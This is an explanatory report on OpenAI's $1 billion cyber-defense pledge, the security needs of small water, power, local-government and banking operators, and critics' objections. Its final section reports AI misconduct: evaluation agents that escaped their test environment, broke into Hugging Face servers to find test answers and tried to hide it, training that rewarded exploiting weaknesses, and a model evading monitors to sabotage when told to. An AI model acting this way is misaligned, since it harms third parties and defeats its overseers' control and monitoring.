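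The list of supporters includes companies from many industries, among them OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Satter, reporting for Reuters, also named Visa, Mastercard, Capital One, General Motors and Shopify, and Crellin added the German companies SAP and Deutsche Telekom. OpenAI approves each addition to the list, which had more than 100 supporters on the first day. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* put the total at over 120, and it had passed 150 by the time of the pledge.

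Few of the organizations the letter is meant to protect had signed it. The blog flyingpenguin found no government, hospital or water utility among the signatories. The signatures are good evidence that large companies, including competitors, share OpenAI's view of the threat, but they don't show what a water utility thinks it needs. Some signatories also had products to sell. TechInformed reported that the password manager 1Password, for example, pointed to products it already offered.

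The letter contains no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money, and it doesn't assign tasks to particular signatories. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, would have liked the companies "to go much further", according to CPO Magazine.

OpenAI's pledge a week later added a sum and a date, and it closely matches the letter's first request to frontier AI companies. The signatories asked for model access, significant funding, training and hands-on support, and OpenAI offered subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI linked the two in its announcement, where it recalled the letter and then described the pledge as its own "major commitment to help".

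The match is weakest on funding, because OpenAI is offering credits, not cash. The letter leaves other spending mainly to governments, and in the United States that spending was uncertain. CISA, the federal agency responsible for helping such operators, lost about a third of its staff last year, as Satter noted. This strengthens the case for private help, but also means the credits may arrive without the public money for staff and equipment that would make them useful.

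The letter's signatories want cybersecurity companies to measure success by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. The only target in OpenAI's announcement is for recipients to use $1 billion of access in six months, and they could meet it without fixing much.

### Which steps are in dispute

The spread of capable models is less disputed than its consequences. Even if a model can carry out an attack in a test, such attacks won't necessarily become common, because criminals may lack the skill to use the model or may do well enough with older methods. People who accept that capable models will spread can therefore still doubt that these attacks will become common within months.

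It is similarly uncertain whether defenders benefit from AI as much as attackers do. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with every serious flaw and see each patch installed. If AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them, small operators could have a longer list of known problems and the same number of people to work on them.

Hardly anyone disputes that these operators need help. Johnson reported that Naz Durakoğlu, a senior Democratic aide on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the two parties agreed "pretty much across the board" on wider use of defensive AI in American infrastructure, though they still differed on regulation. People disagree about whether cost and access are the main obstacles, or whether operators need staff and basic safeguards first.

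Other critics object that OpenAI's own models add to the danger it is rushing to counter, and that it gains customers if defenders accept its account of the threat. Brockman partly anticipated the commercial objection by telling readers that competitors also had suitable tools, and that getting capable AI to defenders quickly mattered more than which tool they chose.

People who distrust OpenAI can also reach much of his conclusion. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argued that only global regulation would work and that it looked impossible. A month before OpenAI offered to pay for AI for defense, Schneier wrote, "We need the best AI on the defense."

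## The operators' case: why water, power and local banks need outside help

Many of the organizations that provide the services on OpenAI's priority list are small, and people notice within hours when those services stop. President Trump had identified a similar group three months before OpenAI did. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to help state and local authorities, "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. OpenAI described its intended recipients as teams defending aging systems on small budgets.

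That description fits some of these organizations much better than others. A large power company already has a security team and a regulator that audits its work, while a village water system may have neither.

### Water and wastewater

About 170,000 public water and wastewater systems serve more than 300 million Americans, according to Wright (2026), who works on infrastructure security at the Idaho National Laboratory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) puts the number of water plants at roughly 151,000 and reports that only about a third supply residential communities all year. Many of the others belong to places with their own supply, such as rural schools and campgrounds.

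About 50,000 systems therefore supply towns with tap water. Small and rural systems make up 91% of these, according to Hill (2026), who testified to Congress for the National Rural Water Association. Hill manages the utility in Russellville, Alabama, where 26 employees run both a drinking water plant and a wastewater plant. The utility has no engineers, lawyers or dedicated compliance staff, so it probably has no security specialist either.

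Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. One of them, Chris Hughes, described himself as "the only door between you know, the Iranians, and our water system" in an interview quoted by McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*

Such places don't hire a specialist because they have too few residents to share the expense. Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents, so a security engineer paid $100,000 a year would cost each of them about $59 in salary alone, compared with ten cents each in a city of a million. Small utilities often rely on contractors to set up their security instead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some of these contractors leave weak or default passwords in place. OpenAI's rules make this harder to fix with Daybreak, because a contractor can't use its own approval to serve clients.

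A short outage can be manageable. When attackers stopped a pump in Braham in July, the town drew on a storage tank and asked residents to save water, and workers had the pump running under manual control within a couple of hours. A longer outage empties the tank, and pressure in the pipes drops. Dirty water can then seep in, so people have to boil their tap water, and firefighters may find the hydrants dry. A failure at a wastewater plant can send untreated sewage into a river.

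Some small operators limit the danger by avoiding connected equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his system because he lacked the time, money and expertise to keep it secure. A utility like his has less need for an AI model that reviews code and network settings, but it gives up the savings from remote monitoring.

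Few binding cybersecurity rules apply to water systems. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the federal agency responsible for the sector's cybersecurity. A 2018 law requires community water systems to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and certify to EPA that they have done so, but only if they serve more than 3,300 people. In 2023, EPA tried to add cybersecurity audits, but dropped the plan after Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and some water industry groups sued.

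Parts of the industry that asks for help also fought a rule that would have shown where help was needed, which complicates the operators' case. Operators respond that following a rule costs money. Braham's mayor, Nate George, complained that states order local governments to upgrade their utilities but "fail to provide the funding to pay for it or maintain it". The American Water Works Association (AWWA) told congressional leaders after the July attacks that water utilities were "historically under-resourced compared to other critical infrastructure sectors". It accepts regulation that accounts for differences in the size and complexity of water systems.

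Private water companies want stricter, more uniform rules. Their association, NAWC (2026), said in August that more than 90% of its members had comprehensive cybersecurity plans, while many other utilities lacked "even basic protections". Its members would find a common standard easier to meet than Cavendish would.

Only about 420 water plants belong to WaterISAC, the sector's center for sharing threat information. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that under half a percent of US water systems were "paying attention to cybersecurity". Membership is a rough measure of attention, because a utility can change its passwords without joining, and Corman's total includes the campgrounds. But even if all 420 were among the 50,000 community systems, they would be less than 1% of them. Cost is one barrier, and in July WaterISAC (2026) began offering a free year's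 membership to eligible rural utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people.

### Electricity

Most Americans buy electricity from large investor-owned companies. These companies serve nearly 250 million people, according to *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (2026), which Aaronson gave to a House subcommittee in January for their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute. Some can spare analysts to work with government experts at the Energy Threat Analysis Center, a federal partnership that studies attacks on the grid.

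The rest of the country depends on about 3,000 utilities owned by towns or by their own customers. Alex Fitzsimmons, testifying for the Department of Energy, told the same hearing that many struggle to defend themselves against foreign governments, "often due to a lack of funding and/or personnel" (*Testimony of Alex Fitzsimmons*, 2026).

Town-owned utilities supply 2,000 communities and more than 55 million people, according to Lotto (2026) in *Testimony of Adrienne Lotto*, given for the American Public Power Association (APPA). Hundreds of these utilities have fewer than 2,000 customers each. Nearly 900 customer-owned rural cooperatives serve 42 million people. Speaking for the cooperatives' national association, Melby (2026) said in *Testimony of Dr. Nathaniel J. Melby* that a cooperative has no shareholders, so its members pay for every security measure through their bills, and that one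 in four member households earns less than $35,000 a year.

Electricity has much stronger cybersecurity rules than water. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts standards with industry experts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. NERC and its regional bodies audit utilities and can impose large fines. But the standards apply to the bulk power system, mainly large power plants and high-voltage lines. They largely don't cover a town utility that buys electricity wholesale and delivers it over local wires.

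Utilities also have to report cyberattacks on the grid to the Department of Energy. 200 organizations have joined a program to help one another restore computer systems after an attack, and Lotto said they serve more than 85% of US electricity customers. A small utility can therefore call on larger ones for help, even if it has no security staff.

She also argued that CISA should exempt the smallest utilities from a planned reporting rule because they pose "a negligible risk to the reliability of the broader grid". If she is right, an attack on one of them would black out the town it serves and probably no others. The argument for subsidizing these utilities' defense then depends on the harm to each town, or on the chance that attackers will hit many of them at once.

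Cooperatives share more of their systems. Dairyland Power Cooperative in Wisconsin, where Melby is chief information officer, sells wholesale power to 24 local cooperatives and 27 municipal utilities. It planned to use a $3.5 million federal award to improve security jointly with 20 of those cooperatives. A supplier like Dairyland has its own technical staff and could probably make better use of an AI model than 20 small offices working separately.

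OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met US power companies in July to discuss using AI to protect the grid, according to a Politico article of 10 September that Johnson cited. Trump administration officials had already urged the AI and power industries to discuss how the new models would affect energy suppliers, APPA vice president Michael Coe told S&P Global (2026) in an interview on 16 July.

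Coe's remarks about frontier models in general give an idea of how small utilities received the subject, though he wasn't speaking about Altman's proposal. "AI is both a shield and a sword," he said, so the industry should defend itself with the same models that its adversaries could use to attack. He added that the new models were making many people nervous, and that if AI finds weaknesses faster, the industry and the government must produce and install patches just as fast. A small utility can't do that alone, since it depends on manufacturers for most patches.

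Utilities from most states also came to OpenAI's gathering in September, though attending didn't commit them to using Daybreak.

### State and local government

The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including counties, cities, school districts and the special districts that run services such as water. In a 2024 survey, 80% of local respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's article on the Center for Internet Security pilot. The true share may be higher, because governments with nobody in charge of security are less likely to answer a survey about it.

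According to the same article, about 46% of state governments met the researchers' benchmark for good security practice, compared with 35% of local governments. The researchers attributed the gap partly to the larger technology budgets that states usually have. Even so, more than half of the states fell short.

A cyberattack on a city can interrupt emergency dispatch, courts, payroll and tax collection at once. In many towns it can also reach the water plant, because the town owns the utility and the same person may look after the computers at city hall and the plant. A city hall's only IT employee is therefore important to several of OpenAI's priority groups.

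No single agency regulates all this. For example, a city has to follow FBI security rules for the criminal records its police use but may face no comparable rules for its public works department's computers.

Brian Calkin of CIS told Cybersecurity Dive that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country." He said AI had made it easier to scan for weaknesses and automate attacks, which once took skill and time. If he is right, a small town can no longer count on being too unimportant to be worth a skilled attacker's time.

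### Community banks, hospitals and open-source maintainers

Roughly 4,000 community banks operate in the United States, and they start from a better position than the utilities. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises each one, and many also answer to a state regulator. Supervisors expect every bank to have an information security program, and their examiners check it. A bank must tell its federal supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. As a result, even a small bank usually has someone whose job includes security.

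An outage at a local bank can stop customers from withdrawing cash or paying by card, and local employers from paying wages. Deposit insurance covers customers' losses if a bank fails, but it doesn't restore access to their accounts during an outage. Community banks tend to rent their account-keeping software from a few outside vendors. Like water utilities, they can use a model to check their own settings and networks, but they have to wait for the vendor to fix flaws in the software.

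Bankers have shown interest in these tools. The Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to strengthen AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2026) highlighted the part of the June order about "equipping community banks with the necessary tools to defend themselves". It appeared three months before OpenAI's pledge, so it is evidence of demand for AI tools but not of support for this program.

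The country also has about 6,000 hospitals. The federal health department enforces security rules for patient records, but those rules mainly protect privacy. The more urgent danger is that a hospital will be unable to treat people. When a hospital's computers fail, staff go back to paper, and ambulances may have to take patients elsewhere.

Open-source maintainers don't run an essential service themselves, but OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70–90% of modern software. Small teams with little time or money maintain many of the critical projects, usually with no security regulator and no paying customers. Daybreak suits them better than it suits a water utility in one respect, because they have the source code and the authority to change it. Everyone who installs the new version can then get the fix.

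### Shrinking federal help

Until 2025, the federal government paid for much of the help that state and local bodies received through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which is run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then ended its cooperative agreement with CIS and moved to a model that StateScoop described as grants, free tools and direct assistance. CIS, which had a reason to stress the danger because it was losing the money, warned at the time that the cuts would "make state and local governments vulnerable to persistent cybersecurity attacks from foreign adversaries".

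Direct assistance also takes people, and CISA lost about a third of its staff in the same year, according to Satter's report for Reuters. EPA works with CISA to protect water systems, as Congress's auditor, GAO (2026), notes, so a smaller CISA has less help to give water systems as well as city halls.

McLaughlin contacted state IT and emergency offices across the country after the July attacks, and those that replied commonly said the water sector lacked the resources and expertise to look for hackers on its own. California escaped disruption in July, but its Office of Emergency Services said federal cuts had "weakened the partnerships, threat intelligence, and technical support" that protect essential services. The state's government is often at odds with the Trump administration, but Fitzsimmons, a federal official, had made a related request in January, when he joined the power industry's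 witnesses in asking Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The law had lapsed the previous September and was then running on a temporary extension.

Grants are the part of the new model that could pay for staff and equipment, but they have been slow to arrive. The main program for small power utilities is the Rural and Municipal Utility Cybersecurity Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $250 million over five years. Split equally among 3,000 utilities, that would be about $17,000 a year each, well short of a salary. By January 2026, the program had helped more than 500 utilities, or about one in six.

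Cooperatives also struggled to get the federal money meant for them. The Department of Energy had announced $80 million in awards to support more than 400 cooperatives but had not yet released much of it, Melby testified. He estimated that $160 million of the original sum remained, with less than a year until the program's authorization ran out. Cooperatives had to compete even for technical assistance, and the smallest had no staff to write the applications. OpenAI could run into the same difficulty, since applicants for its credits must also fill out a form and be approved. The House voted on 29 June to renew the federal program, according to *House Passes Miller-Meeks Bill to Strengthen Cybersecurity for Rural and Municipal Utilities* (Office of Congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks, 2026), but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

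Water systems have received less. EPA (2025) offered just over $9 million to protect them from cyberattacks and extreme weather, and limited it to midsize and large systems. In 2021, Congress set up a separate grant program for state and local governments with $1 billion over four years, the same sum that OpenAI wants defenders to use in six months. Tisdale (2026), a witness at a House hearing on water security in May, recommended that Congress reform the grant program.

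### What the sector bodies ask for

The associations that represent these operators agree that their members need outside help. Most of what they ask for is something other than AI.

| Body | Members | Main requests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWWA | Water utilities | Federal cybersecurity funding, training for utilities of all sizes, regulation that takes account of size |
| NAWC | Private water companies | Uniform standards and a new organization to advise on them |
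| APPA, represented by Lotto | Town-owned power utilities | Renewed grants, lighter reporting rules for the smallest utilities, legal protection for sharing information |
| National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, represented by Melby | Rural power cooperatives | Release of grants already awarded, technical help without a competition |

These requests went mainly to Congress, which controls grants and laws but can't hand out Daybreak accounts, so the absence of AI from the list is weak evidence that operators don't want it. Melby did list "more advanced cyber technologies" among the uses for the delayed grants, after hiring professionals and carrying out more assessments. Tisdale asked Congress to have EPA develop AI tools for small utilities, and her next recommendation was for "circuit riders", experts who would travel from one rural water system to another.

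The warmest statements about OpenAI's program come from Calkin and from Errol Weiss of the health sector's information-sharing center. Weiss welcomed subsidized access for hospitals, and Calkin said in the pilot's announcement that AI "has the potential to be a game changer" for state and local defenders. Both men know the operators' problems well, but CIS is OpenAI's partner in the pilot, and defenders in Weiss's sector are also due to work with OpenAI.

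Private help also leaves open who will pay later. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, runs a project that sends volunteer experts to rural water utilities, and he wants the federal government to take over the cost. "We can't fund it with philanthropy forever," he told McLaughlin. Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, thought customers would have to contribute too, perhaps 10 cents more on an electricity bill and 15 cents on a water bill. He expected even that to be hard to sell to people already angry about rising prices and data centers.

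## The view that staff and basic safeguards matter more than AI tools

The operators' associations mostly asked Congress for people and money, and several security specialists doubt that AI tools can make up for a lack of either. These specialists think a small utility's main difficulty is that nobody has time to deal with the weaknesses it already knows about.

Suppose a model reviews a water utility's files in an afternoon and reports 40 real problems. Each takes eight hours of staff time to confirm, schedule, fix and test, so the whole list takes 320 hours. If the utility's only IT employee can spare four hours a week, she needs 80 weeks. A model that produced the same list in five minutes would barely change that. If a technician joined her for two eight-hour days a week, they would finish in 16 weeks.

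The Next Web argued that such software helps an organization "that has somebody to read the output", and that most of the eligible organizations have nobody. It gave no figures, and its claim fits village water systems much better than community banks, which examiners expect to have a security program. But water systems and local governments are near the top of OpenAI's priority list, and many have at most one person for security work.

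Many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems, according to Axios. An IT specialist who finds an intruder on an office computer would normally disconnect it and reinstall its software. Doing the same to the controller that doses chlorine could leave a town with untreated water. A plant operator knows this but may not understand firewall rules. A model can supply much of the general IT knowledge, but not details of the plant such as which valve sticks or which alarm the night shift ignores.

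Tatyana Bolton of Monument Advocacy holds a milder version of this view. She told The Register that OpenAI's attention to OT was "excellent" and that operators "must get prepared now", but that credits alone would not solve OT's underlying problems (reproduced in Autobound, 2026).

### Why operational technology is slow to change

John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells software for updating connected devices, has called the pace of fixing vulnerabilities "glacial". His company benefits if customers want faster fixes, but the delays have practical causes that a faster scanner doesn't remove.

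The first is age. A utility often keeps a PLC for as long as the pump it runs, which can be decades, while an office may replace its laptops every four or five years. Replacing a PLC early means paying for new hardware, rewriting its program and testing the whole station again. The engineering firm Stantec says that obsolescence "starts on day one" and lists a water utility's continuing OT costs as hardware upgrades, licenses, warranties and a stock of spare parts.

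Old equipment also keeps other old equipment in use. CSO Online (2026) published a first-hand account of a substation that connects a large offshore wind farm to the grid. The control room had three new dashboards ready for AI, but a maintenance laptop taped up inside a cabinet ran Windows 7 and had received no patches since 2017. Nobody could throw it away because it was the only device there that could still communicate with the protection relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. The site evidently had money for new technology, so a small budget can't be the whole explanation.

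The second cause is that equipment usually has to stop for an update. To update a PLC's built-in software, a technician typically halts the PLC, loads the new version and restarts it, and may also have to reload the control program. Meanwhile, the pump has to be off or under manual control. So the utility has to agree on a maintenance window, a period when it can do without the equipment. The IT employee, the plant operators and often an outside contractor all have to be available, and the tank has to be full. A large plant with spare pumps and controllers can update them one at a time, but a small station may have only one of each and a few suitable days a year.

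The equipment then has to restart, and it may fail to. Some older PLCs store their program in battery-backed memory. If the battery has died unnoticed, the program is lost when the power goes off, and the only other copy may be on a retired contractor's computer. Hard drives and power supplies that have run for a decade can also fail on restarting. An operator may therefore refuse to restart a working system to fix a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, because the chance of attack is small and restarting creates an immediate risk.

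Operators also depend on manufacturers for patches, and a manufacturer may no longer support an old product. Even an ordinary Windows update can be a problem if the supplier has tested the control software only with an earlier version. Installing the update without the supplier's agreement could leave the utility without help when something breaks.

This history makes operators wary of automated changes. If an automatic update breaks a website, someone can restore the previous version within an hour, but an update that changes the level at which a pump starts may cause a tank to overflow or run dry before anyone notices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, advises operators to train their staff in the risks of AI and to assess whether they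 have a good case for using it in OT at all.

OpenAI's design partly addresses this concern. On its Daybreak page, OpenAI promises to keep "trusted access and action under human control", and people review the fixes its agents prepare. These reviews make the tool safer, but each one takes time from someone who understands the plant, which limits how much work the tool can save.

### Protecting a device that nobody can patch

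Compensating controls leave a flaw in place and put something between it and an attacker.

Suppose a PLC at a booster station accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it, and its manufacturer no longer issues updates. The utility could protect it in several ways:

- It could take the PLC off the public internet, so that an attacker has to get into the utility's own network first.
- It could put the PLC on a separate section of the network, behind a firewall that lets only one engineering computer reach it. This is called segmentation.
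- It could require contractors to connect through an encrypted link with a second login step, such as a code from a phone.
- If the PLC has a physical key switch, the operator could turn it to the setting that prevents anyone from changing the program remotely, and take out the key.
- It could install a device that inspects messages on their way to the PLC and blocks those that would exploit the known flaw. Vendors call this virtual patching.

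*Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, begins with the simplest of these safeguards, which is removing OT connections to the public internet. It puts this first because attackers can quickly find exposed devices by searching for open ports, and the devices' own login protections are weak by modern standards. An attacker who finds a PLC this way may not need an unknown flaw or an AI model to get in.

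Palo Alto Networks' *The Water-Sector Reckoning Is Here* argues that a water utility can segment its network and shield its old controllers without waiting for a maintenance window, and can schedule patching separately. The company sells products for this, and its claim is slightly overstated, because putting a firewall into an existing link normally interrupts the connection for a while. That interruption is usually easier to arrange than a controller restart, though, because a PLC can keep running its pump from its own program while the link is down.

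Compensating controls also need upkeep. A firewall rule no longer protects a pump if a contractor reopens the port for a repair. A filter for one known flaw may let through an attack on another. An attacker who takes over the one permitted engineering computer can reach the PLC just as the engineer does. Someone has to test each control when it is installed and again after later changes.

None of this protects equipment that the utility has forgotten it owns. CISA's *Asset Inventory Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2025), issued with several foreign agencies, includes an appendix to help water utilities classify their equipment. An inventory can start with purchase records and network data, but Security Magazine notes that many devices go undiscovered and that some critical older ones are incompatible with modern management tools. Someone has to visit the pump stations and open the cabinets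 to find those devices.

### Paying for the basics first

Donald McFarlane, an advisory board member at the security company Xcape, would put this kind of work ahead of AI. CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* quotes his response to the open letter of 27 August, which was dated a week before OpenAI announced its $1 billion. He saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter. He wanted to know that the public had paid for five basic safeguards before it paid for "putting AI on top of insecure infrastructure". The table lists the safeguards, the work each involves and the help a model might give.

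| McFarlane's safeguard | What people at the utility have to do | Where a model could help |
|---|---|---|
| Remove PLCs from the public internet | Find every connection, including modems at remote stations, and close it | Read firewall settings and point out open ports |
| Secure remote access | Replace shared passwords, add a second login step, agree on new arrangements with contractors | Write instructions for the utility's own equipment |
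| Segment networks | Buy and install equipment, then check that the plant still runs | Draft a network plan and firewall rules |
| Maintain backups | Copy the PLC programs and practice restoring them | Draft a recovery procedure |
| Make somebody responsible for security | Give one person the job and the hours to do it | Very little |

McFarlane's complaint about public money doesn't apply to the pledge, because OpenAI is paying for the credits itself. But a utility that accepts free credits still needs staff time to apply, set up the tools and deal with the findings, which could delay basic work such as changing default passwords. This conflict mostly disappears if staff use the model to plan the password changes. The order in which a utility does things therefore matters more than whether it uses AI.

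John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who commented on the letter in the same article, objected more to how little the companies offered than to the tools. He said many of them earn billions from security customers and asked why they don't provide some services "at no cost to municipalities and other organizations that simply cannot afford them". He also asked for free threat intelligence feeds, which provide current information about attackers and their methods. He described a huge number of the organizations concerned as "understaffed, underfunded, and under attack".

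Strand acknowledged that some companies already give such help. Dragos's Community Defense Program provides training and all of the company's industrial security software, according to its chief executive, Lee, in *Back in Military Service*. OpenAI's pledge partly met Strand's request. But he had also stressed that many of the signatories have the expertise "to directly help them", and credits for model use are not the same as in-person help from an engineer.

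### What training and hands-on help can change

OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It promises training and hands-on help, and its September announcement describes the goal as fixing vulnerabilities faster, not only finding more. The August open letter lists excessive permissions, misconfigurations and weak authentication among the causes of the present danger. It also calls for compensating controls, checks that those controls work, and interim guidance from manufacturers and installers. McFarlane could have endorsed nearly all of this, so the two sides disagree mainly about who will do the work.

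AI could also make scarce staff more productive. In the invented example, if the model halved the staff time for each problem to four hours by drafting the fix, the test and the instructions, the whole list would take 40 weeks instead of 80. That is still longer than the six months in which OpenAI wants recipients to use their credits. But if the model and the operators could identify the five most dangerous problems, fixing those would take 20 hours of staff time, spread over five weeks. For a small utility, ranking problems well may be more useful than finding more of them.

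AI tools should also be compared with what small utilities have now. West Yost's *AI Guardrails #4*, from a water engineering consultancy, says that many smaller utilities have no security operations center, the team that watches a network for attacks. It suggests that even imperfect AI analysis, "used thoughtfully", might improve on that. This is a consultant's opinion, not a trial result, but it points to a weakness in the case for waiting. A town that can't hire a specialist this year may not be able to next year either, and in the meantime a model could at least explain a suspicious log entry to the employee who has to decide whether to call for help. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, urges small operators to act on OpenAI's offer immediately, but warns that "tooling alone won't fix architectural exposure".

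Training helps less when an organization's main shortage is time. A two-day course would use up four weeks of the invented employee's security hours. She would probably work faster afterward, but she would still have only four hours a week. If she left for a better-paid job, the utility would lose what she had learned. A utility with nobody to train needs someone else to do the work, either through a managed service or on loan.

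Hands-on help comes closest to meeting the objection because it can add working hours. OpenAI's account of its help to water systems after the summer's attacks is encouraging, but those teams were dealing with an emergency. Managers clear people's schedules and outside experts make themselves available in an emergency, while routine repairs get less attention.

Public programs may supply some of the missing people. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House and Texas are launching a pilot called Project Watershed 250 to help protect local water utilities. But a rural utility may not have time even to look into OpenAI's offer. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*, relayed SecurityWeek's observation that OpenAI had disclosed few details about costs and eligibility. The one employee who would use the tools therefore has to spend some of her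 four hours finding out whether she can have them.

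## The view that OpenAI is adding to the danger it offers to reduce

Some critics object to OpenAI itself. They say it builds the capability it warns about, has failed to control its own models, and benefits from the alarm. By contrast, people who think utilities need staff more than software can still welcome OpenAI's offer as partial help.

### A "Critical" model on the day of the pledge

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules from December 2023 that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. GPT-5.6 Sol reached "High" for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the pledge, is its first model to reach "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

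- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

Both conditions describe work that has usually taken skilled people. Someone who got such a model to do that work would need much less skill.

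OpenAI based the rating on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this second test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and built working attacks from them.

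OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the August statement. TechRadar added in the headline of *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI "releases it anyway".

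OpenAI expects attacks to spread because models around the world are becoming more capable. Its own models are among the most capable. The Next Web called the company's warning "a statement about the industry it leads as much as about anyone else". On this view, OpenAI contributed to the problem that utilities now need help with, and the $1 billion pays for part of the damage.

### How far the restrictions go

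Most customers did not get the abilities OpenAI had measured. A limited set of organizations in Daybreak received Astra first, and paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users could use Astra for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but that it would not create exploits for them. The staggered release annoyed some users, and TechRadar reported that Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon.

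OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense.

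A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one jailbreak attempt in twelve worked, and an attacker can try many times. But an attacker would also have to get past the released product's other safeguards, which the jailbreak tests leave out, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

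OpenAI's broader reply is that other developers will reach the same capability anyway. That reply is incomplete even if they are close behind. OpenAI's case for the pledge depends on a few months making a large difference to defenders, and if they do, giving attackers new skills a few months early would matter too. Whether Astra's release did that depends on how well its safeguards work against people determined to misuse it.

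OpenAI also argues that defenders gain from early access. So far, that is truer of its older models than of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would open advanced cyber work with Astra to Daybreak Blue after the first testers, but utilities with only Blue access were still waiting in late November. The restrictions that make the release safer have also kept Astra's strongest capabilities from most of the people the pledge is meant for.

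Limits on customers would not restrain someone who stole a copy of Astra, so OpenAI encrypts the model's saved versions and restricts who can access them. Their safety also depends on how well the company protects its internal systems, which failed a serious test in July.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that it never planned to release. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. AI agents running on these models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

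Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Altman wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

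The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that an agent had tried to hide its actions.

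A 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff had decided the test could continue. A month before the alert, another team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on early signals. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings.

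Jake Williams, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, thought the timeline made it clear that OpenAI's security team knew what its agents were exploiting and still did not add enough monitoring. He called this "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit appreciated that OpenAI had published the details but thought they made the company look worse. She also criticized OpenAI for telling defenders to learn from the incident without saying what to do, and would have liked it to fund a public working group on new controls. OpenAI's pledge a week later paid for access and training, not for such a group.

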